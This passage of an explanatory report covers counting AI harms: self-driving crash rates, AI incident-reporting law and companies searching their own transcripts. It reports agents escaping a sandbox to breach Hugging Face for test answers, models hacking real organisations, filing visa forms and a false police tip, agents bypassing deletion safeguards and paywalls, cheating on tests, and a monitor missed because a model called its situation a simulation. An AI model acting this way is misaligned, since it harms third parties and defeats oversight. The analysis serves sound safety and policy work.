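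### When the method gives no answer

Two other cases ended without a class. One is wrongful arrests after a face-recognition error, with fewer than ten documented American cases a year. The closest measure of use is about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years, but state and local police run most such searches, and nobody compiles their totals.

Deliberate harms are especially hard to divide by exposure, because attackers do not publish their attempts. Investment scams that use deepfakes are an example. The FBI's complaint centre received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud of every kind in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that under 5 per cent of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer bureau, and nobody records how many people the scammers approached without success.

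Refusing to classify is useful because it shows which figure is missing. For face recognition, requiring police forces to publish how many searches they run would supply much of the denominator.

### Self-driving cars

Santoro calls self-driving cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely disappears. Miles driven are an obvious unit of use, and crash reporting is compulsory. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

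Sensors in driverless cars record a collision, and the company usually learns of it at once. Records are much less complete for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays responsible. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers both, but warns that manufacturers may never learn of a driver-assistance crash unless the owner contacts them. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data can therefore report more crashes than a rival even if its cars are just as safe.

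Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They gave the "mitigating" class a weight of 91 per cent.

That weight looks too high, partly because the mileage figures are less reliable than Santoro suggests. NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. The 2025 mileage figure comes from an industry association's totals and from milestones announced by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, scaled up by a guess at Waymo's share of the industry. That share works out at 49 per cent from one source and 68 per cent from another, and Mengesha and colleagues used the average. The lower share would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 crashes per million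 miles, and the higher one at about 7.5.

The reporting rules also changed partway through the comparison. The old order required companies to report every crash with the system engaged, however slight. Since 16 June 2025, less serious crashes have been reportable mainly when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The new order also ended most double reporting of the same crash, as NHTSA explained in a May 2026 notice. Both changes reduce the 2025 count whether or not the cars improved.

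If the true rate had stayed at 9.4 crashes per million miles and the estimate of 187 million miles is right, companies would have had about 1,760 crashes in 2025, some 740 more than they reported. The new rules covered only half the year and are unlikely to have removed that many from the count. With the lower mileage estimate, however, about 270 missing crashes would explain the whole decline. That number is plausible because in 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Mengesha and colleagues had assumed that the crash counts were accurate to within a factor of 1.1.

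Mismatched data can cause worse trouble. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million miles that companies reported to California's motor vehicle department, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. This rate is inflated because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles from only one. It is still less than a fifth of the 9.4 that Mengesha and colleagues calculated from mandatory reports. Much of the difference must come from scratches and dents too minor for newspapers to cover.

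### Correcting the human figures

The rate of 1.67 is also close to the American rate for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. According to the paper, this similarity should not be given much weight, because the database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. Any comparison with human drivers has this problem, because self-driving companies must report crashes that people might settle without calling the police. The human figures therefore need correcting for crashes that the police never recorded.

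The usual correction comes from Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a study for NHTSA. They estimated that 59.7 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 31.9 per cent of crashes with injuries were missing from police records, and they treated the record of fatal crashes as complete. The share of injured people missing from the records fell from 33.9 per cent for minor injuries to 6.3 per cent for serious ones, and to zero for the most severe.

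The estimates come mainly from telephone interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had been in a crash within the previous year. The interviewers asked whether anyone had reported the crash to the police or an insurer. For property damage, the researchers also used insurance records, which contained far more claims than the interviews implied. For injuries, they multiplied the survey's result by 1.51 to include passengers other than the person interviewed.

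An analyst applies the correction by dividing the police count by the share of crashes that the police record. That share is 0.681 for injury crashes, which raises the human rate by 47 per cent. For property damage it is 0.403, which makes the rate two and a half times as high.

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82 per cent lower than the corrected human benchmark of 3.77. Even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent.

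Crashes in which an airbag went off are a useful check, because Waymo does not correct their numbers for unreported crashes. Nobody has estimated how many go unreported, but an airbag crash is hard to conceal. Waymo's rate was 0.29 per million miles against 1.61 for human drivers, again a reduction of 82 per cent. For serious injuries, also uncorrected, the reduction was 95 per cent. If the police miss some of these crashes, the comparison understates the difference. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

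Two adjustments matter as much as the missing reports when comparing a company's crash rate with that of human drivers. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's record counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the second rate. Some miles are also more dangerous than others. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, and the company weights the human figures by where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

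Waymo is reporting on itself, but the crashes come from compulsory filings, and it publishes their identifiers so that others can check the sums. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists peer-reviewed versions of the comparison at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, the first of which found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes. It also cites a study that found substantial reductions in insurance claims, which do not depend on whether the police wrote a report. Waymo staff worked on that study as well. Waymo concedes that the 32 per cent correction is a national figure and that the share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities.

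### Whether a steady bias cancels out

Most AI harms have no study like that of Blincoe and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can still be valid without one, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods with the same method. The algebra is right. If a database captures 1 harm in 200 in both years, the 200 drops out when one count is divided by the other. But the reporting probability may not stay the same from one year to the next.

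The share of human-driven car crashes reported to police changes slowly. A telephone survey for NHTSA in 1981 found that 47 per cent of crashes went unreported, and another completed in 2010 found about 30 per cent. The reported share therefore rose from 53 to about 70 per cent, enough to raise the police count by about a third over 29 years even if the number of crashes stayed the same. That is only about 1 per cent a year, so it would barely affect a comparison of neighbouring years.

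Changes in the recording system are more abrupt. NHTSA replaced the sample behind its national injury estimates in 2016, and the estimates jumped. Blincoe and colleagues attribute the rise to more accurate counting and some start-up problems, and conclude that injuries had been fairly stable for a decade. An analyst who knows when such a change happened, as with the new crash-reporting rules of June 2025, can allow for it.

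News coverage of AI has no such fixed dates, and it can shift quickly. In the self-harm case, individual entries in the AI Incident Database tripled, from two to six, while estimated failed responses rose by a factor of 1.7. If these figures are taken at face value, the chance that a failure led to an entry rose by about 80 per cent in one year. This is a weak measurement, because the numbers are tiny and most of the entries concern far graver events than a bad reply, but it is still reason to doubt that reporting was steady.

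Mengesha and colleagues avoid the problem in that case by using the database only as a minimum, which is so far below their estimate that it barely affects the result. Their trend depends on OpenAI measuring its failures consistently from one model to the next. OpenAI warns that when the conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. The measurement error would have to change by a factor of about 1.8 between the two years to reverse the fall in harm per conversation. That is a large change compared with the slow drift in police crash reports, but only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check whether it happened.

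## The case for a duty to report

AI companies hold much of the information missing from the news record and from estimates of how much people use their systems. Some policy researchers want the law to require these companies to disclose part of it, and their usual model is aviation. Airlines must report crashes. Reports of errors and close calls, which are far more common, come voluntarily from the people involved, who receive protection for reporting them.

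Voluntary reporting matters alongside a duty to report because most events that people could learn from do no damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries and cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and under 1 per cent caused major harm. A duty to report only disasters would miss nearly all of those incidents.

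### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over them.

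Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She describes the error on a form and sends it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone her to fill gaps. They stamp the strip with the date, send it back to her and keep no copy. They remove the names of people and companies from her account, and generalize or delete any dates and times that could identify the flight. NASA adds many of these accounts to a database that anyone can search, and sends an alert when a report reveals an urgent hazard.

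Federal rules bar the FAA from using the report against her. If the FAA learns of the error in another way, such as from radar data, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the error was inadvertent, it has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and she filed her report within ten days of the error, or of when she knew or should have known about it. She can use the stamped strip to prove when she filed.

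The system does not cover accidents or crimes. If a report describes one, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. The FAA also gives no waiver for an error that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.

Wei and Heim put the total at over two million reports. The reports are good at revealing hazards, but their number does not show how often pilots make mistakes, because pilots choose which mistakes to report and have the most to gain from filing when they suspect that the FAA already knows. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to its confidentiality, its legal protection and the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry in its design.

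The model has worked less well outside aviation. NASA also runs a close-call programme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which are rare in the AI industry. Airline incidents stay within one industry, while a general-purpose chatbot can do harm in a bank, a school or a hospital.

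### The law in December 2026

No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and bills to create such a duty have stalled in Congress. The European Union and several American states have passed laws of their own.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | In force |
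| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little effect until December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
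| White House task force | AI developers | Immediately | No stated penalty |

Frontier models are the most capable ones, which these laws identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

The EU has the broadest definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Credit scoring is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so if the hypothetical lender that penalised certain postcodes operated in the EU, the discrimination could count as a reportable incident.

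Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems start. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Article 55 duty on developers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

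Article 73 may also miss harms that no single system causes. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that each incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms at German fuel stations that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. The draft also gives users, academics and campaign groups no formal way to report incidents.

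California's definition is much narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois have adopted it word for word. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
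- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

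Only the last of these can apply before anyone gets hurt. Discrimination, fraud and false accusations would not qualify unless the damage passed $1 billion. A company that uses someone else's model has no duty to report either, because the California and New York laws bind only developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

California's reports also add little to the public count. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and outsiders will get only an annual summary of anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

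### The Hugging Face breach

The first major test of the definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. AI agents built on the models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible.

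At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach caused no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena examine each part of the clause. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is hard to say whether they deceived anyone or simply used every available means to finish the task. It is also unclear whether the exemption for evaluations applies. The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, though KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes tests of this kind.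 Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet.

Their main complaint is that a company must settle all these questions before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help settle them.

The emergency office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Wei and Heim warn that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm an agency with reports of little use. But the Hugging Face breach was not trivial, and a threshold that excludes it will exclude most of the warnings that come before a disaster.

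OpenAI did notify European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The brief adds that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

### The White House's demand

The federal government took a firmer tone in October, after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced days earlier, responded that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports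 that the task force described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The statement gave no means of enforcement, and the task force is not a regulator. The accord that the leading AI companies signed at the White House in September contains no duty to notify and no deadline.

The clearest federal definition is in voluntary guidance that three agencies published on 16 October. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach would probably both count as control incidents. An agent hijacked by an attacker doesn't count, because the guidance treats it as following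 instructions. Dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives within its normal limits doesn't count either, and neither does fraud that a person commits using AI. Companies that adopted the guidance would report more loss-of-control events than California requires, but few of the harms in the public databases.

In November, task force officials asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. This resembles aviation's protection for people who report incidents, but it would cover more. NASA's system protects individual employees and excludes accidents, whereas this proposal would protect companies, possibly after they had harmed someone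 else.

### What the reformers disagree about

Reformers agree that the current rules are too narrow, but they disagree about who should have to report. The broadest proposal is from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, which summarises a March 2024 report, proposes a single federal framework with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone could report others voluntarily, and the public would have an easy way to file reports. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, much as safety boards investigate transport accidents. CSET argues against a purely voluntary system partly because relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared.

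GovAI focuses on the developers of the most advanced models. It would require them to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and to preserve specified data. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. GovAI also suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

Matias and Zhang (2026), of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that it is a mistake to focus on developers. They want reports from every stage of the supply chain, including businesses that build products on a model and businesses that use those products. In their view, the computation used in training is a poor guide to the risk from an agent, which depends more on how much autonomy it has, which tools it can use and where it operates. Anyone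 can also download an open model and run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot see what happens.

Evidence from aviation gives some support for collecting reports from many sources. A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, cited by Wei and Heim, found that air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added detail to another 7 per cent from other sources. But long chains of responsibility can produce duplicate rules. American cybersecurity has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

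Wei and Heim argue that learning from incidents usually conflicts with holding companies to account, since people do not volunteer evidence that may lead to a fine. They do not endorse a single design. Separate systems could serve the two purposes, as they do in aviation. The conflict is sharper for AI because a company's report may describe what its engineers knew and which safeguards failed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that such a report would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

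Mandatory reporting can work when the rules have few loopholes. Research cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring American companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

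### Nobody can report what nobody noticed

The main objection to a reporting duty is that it does nothing about harms that go undetected. In the illustrative chain of five steps with which 1 harm in 220 reached a database, a perfectly enforced duty would make disclosure and capture certain. The reporting probability would then be

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05,

or 1 in 20. That is an elevenfold improvement, but 19 harms in 20 would still go uncounted, because nobody noticed them, nobody traced them to an AI system, or no record survived.

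Companies have already missed events of this kind. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that took two months to notice one could still report it on time. Such a rule can even reward companies for not looking, because the deadline never starts if they don't discover the incident. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms fearing lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records.

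Supporters reply that the law can require companies to look for incidents. The EU's rules for high-risk systems already include a duty to monitor them after they go on sale, although the duty has little practical force until the postponed rules start. The American guidance of October 2026 covers detection as well as reporting and recommends logs that are hard to tamper with, but it is voluntary. GovAI's proposal on preserving data would give investigators records to examine even if the company had missed the event. Legislators could also borrow from the FAA's ten-day rule and count the reporting deadline from when a company should have known about an incident.

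If monitoring raised both detection and the survival of records to 90 per cent in the same example, the reporting probability would be 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16, or about 1 in 6. Attribution, still at 20 per cent, would be the weakest step. A developer's logs can show that an agent submitted a form or broke into a server. They are much less likely to show what a user did after a conversation ended, or that an applicant was denied a loan because of their postcode.

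Regulators would also need a way to check that companies were looking for harms properly. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has said the government will not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. The task force was still considering how to verify their claims. Open models are a harder case because their developers cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Businesses that run open models could take on the duty to monitor and report, as Matias and Zhang's approach implies, but a criminal who released a worm would not comply.

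## The case for searching the records of AI systems

News stories and mandatory reports both depend on somebody noticing the harm first. Some companies and researchers think companies should instead search the records of their AI systems routinely, without waiting for a complaint. These records can be unusually complete. The operator of a chatbot can keep every message, and the transcript of an AI agent lists each action the agent took, the result, and often the reasoning the model wrote along the way. Companies would search for triggers, which are signs that harm may have occurred and that a person should read further. Airlines already do something similar with flight data, and some hospitals do it with patient charts.

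Searching the records of AI systems can find harms that the victims don't know about. It also makes attribution easier, at least for things an agent did itself, because the log belongs to a known model. Whoever runs the search knows how many transcripts it covered, so the same search provides both the number of harms and the exposure. The best evidence for this approach is a series of disclosures in 2026, most of them by Anthropic.

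### How the 2026 cases came to light

The first case, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came to light because Hugging Face noticed it. OpenAI was running the agents but did not acknowledge their part until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

Anthropic responded by checking its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a set-up error had left a test connected to the internet when it was supposed to be isolated, and a model meant to attack a fictional target gained access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Anthropic notified its testing partner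 and tried to contact the three victims on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so neither was about to complain. The search took only about a day, so most of the delay came from nobody having looked. Anthropic conceded that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed for Fortune in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), praised the review but found the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning.

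The July search also missed a case. In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when they found a set that the search had left out. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of another model. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

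Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from model training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Looking at the cases together also showed that one outside partner had built all four tests, which no single victim could have known.

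The words "similar or worse severity" excluded milder cases. Anthropic later looked for those too, and published a batch on 9 October. Models had submitted forms they should not have and obtained public data that was supposed to require a fee or a token, sometimes on government websites. Search Engine Journal gives the fullest account of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip written as if by an unnamed person who remembered seeing someone near the scene.

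The police department's system marked the July tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The tip's name and contact fields were blank, so the police had no obvious way of knowing that a machine had written it.

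The 20 visa applications that a model submitted to the State Department are harder to date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that 19 were submitted in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both batches in 2026, with the single application first. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a department spokesman on the total but gives no dates. PJ Media's version is probably correct because it is more specific about its source. If so, the 19 applications went unnoticed for over a year.

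| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa applications | August 2025, or possibly August 2026 | Late September 2026 | Over 13 months, or 1 to 2 |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| First three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| One visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
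| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

These disclosures are hard to count. Anthropic's October report left out the names of the outside organisations, in some cases at their request, so the public learned about the murder tip and the visa forms partly from the police and the State Department. On 25 October, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had gone around a paywall to reach Georgia's aggregate voter counts, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026). The earlier report had described a model getting paid data from an unnamed state agency without paying. A database editor would have to guess whether the two accounts describe the same incident.

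### Why most alarms are false

Anthropic's July figures work out to one affected run in about 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the models had been told to hack something and ran without the safeguards of the released versions. But it gives an idea of how rare the target of a log search can be, and when the target is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

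Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless runs. Both percentages are invented. Applied to the July runs, it would give

real cases flagged: 6 × 0.9 = 5.4
false alarms: 141,000 × 0.001 = 141

or about 146 flags, of which about 5 are real. The positive predictive value is 5.4/146.4, a little under 4 per cent. That sounds poor, but it is a very useful result. A team would read 146 transcripts instead of 141,006 and could expect to find five of the six cases. The reading would still take a while, because the runs in which the real break-ins happened lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each.

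The same detector would be impractical on 481 million transcripts. If these contained only the seven affected runs that Anthropic now knows about, the detector would flag about six of them along with 481,000 harmless ones, or some 76,000 flags for each real case. A larger search therefore needs a far lower false alarm rate, or a second detector to check the transcripts the first one flags.

Anthropic chose a second detector, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent of the total) that its first pass flagged. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of those, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. But a second stage can also miss real cases. If each stage catches 90 per cent of them and the stages' mistakes are independent, the two together catch 81 per cent.

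The mistakes may well not be independent, especially when an AI system does the reading. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A monitor designed to read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. An automated reader is most likely to miss the logs that a reviewer most needs to see, those in which the AI system misdescribes its own situation.

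Sensitivity is hard to check from the results. The large scan found the four known incidents again, but this is a fairly weak test because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the detector passed as harmless would also help little. At a rate of one affected run in 23,500, someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding a real case, even if the detector had missed every one.

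### Searching what users post in public

People outside the companies can't run these searches, but they can collect transcripts that users choose to share. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this on X (formerly Twitter) to look for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that was either covert or in pursuit of such goals, but not both, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

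The researchers' software searched for posts that combined words for AI systems with words suggesting scheming, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared conversation. After a first screening, it scored each report out of 9 for how clearly the evidence showed scheming. Reports that scored at least 5 qualified, and multiple reports of the same event counted as one incident. More than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 yielded 698 incidents, or roughly one for every 260 transcripts. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but in some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and users lost important work.

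The method needs no company's permission and can cover every developer's models at once. It can pick up a case within minutes, while an incident database may take weeks or months to add one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many people who use AI at work, or who worry about its safety, post there.

Collecting incidents from users' posts makes cases easier to find but the sample less representative. A user must notice the behaviour and think it worth posting, so the sample misses scheming that a system hides well and probably leans towards clumsy attempts. People can crop or fake screenshots. Links to shared conversations are much harder to fake, but they do not capture agents that work outside a chat window. The total also depends on the cut-off, and a pass mark of 4 or 6 would have given a different number from the same posts.

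Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October and March, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that increased discussion cannot explain the whole rise. Relative to those posts, incidents rose about 2.9-fold. AI systems may have misbehaved more often, or people may have used agents 2.9 times as much, with no change in the rate of incidents per session. The second explanation is plausible because coding agents spread quickly in this period. The number of posts discussing scheming is also an imperfect measure of how readily people share screenshots of it. The 698 cases are good evidence that behaviour seen in laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

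The posts and the company logs also record different incidents. No user was watching when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police, so nobody could have posted about it.

### What an outside investigator would need

Companies that search their own logs decide which files to include, how serious a case must be to count, and how much to publish. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that on the day Anthropic described its fourth break-in, news came out that independent investigators had found OpenAI's agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Cost is another obstacle. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could carry out such a scan.

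Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what an investigator would have to see in order to explain an incident. They trace causes to the way a developer built the system, to the circumstances in which the agent was working, and to the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. Testing these explanations takes three kinds of information:

| Information | What it can reveal | Example |
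|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the user's requests and the model's written reasoning | Whether the agent misunderstood the task or knew what it was doing | An OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat on a coding test |
| System documentation and access | Whether training or the developer's standing instructions were at fault | A change to those instructions led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations |
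| Records of the agent's tools | Whether a tool failed or returned bad information | In a hypothetical case, a support agent gives generic advice because the order system has stopped answering it |

Public incident databases rarely include these records, because the databases rely on public information and companies treat much of this material as sensitive. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the businesses that run agents to keep the records and give them to investigators on request.

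Anthropic's experience supports the second row of the table. In July it said, based largely on what its models had written, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn the claim and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Staff reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from midway through the transcripts with the evidence changed. One model mostly kept attacking even when the signs that its targets were real became clearer. An outsider with the transcripts but no access to the models could not have run that experiment.

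The missed January case suggests that investigators also need a full inventory of the transcripts that exist. An investigator who receives only the flagged transcripts can check what share of them were flagged correctly, but cannot tell what the search missed.

METR's access to Anthropic is the closest thing to such an arrangement. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic released only one transcript to the public, lightly redacted, saying that releasing others could expose the organisations its models had attacked. METR's terms are generous, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could decline.

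Searching customers' conversations raises a bigger privacy problem. The sets of records that Anthropic listed in its large scan came from its own testing and training. Companies also look for abuse by their users, and Anthropic (2026) has published a selection of cases it identified between December 2025 and August 2026. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans, and few would expect a stranger to read what they wrote. Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoided this problem by using posts that people had already made public and removing the usernames. An investigator looking into harms that users have not publicised would need either the users' consent or a way to search the logs without reading most of them.

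### Where the logs stop

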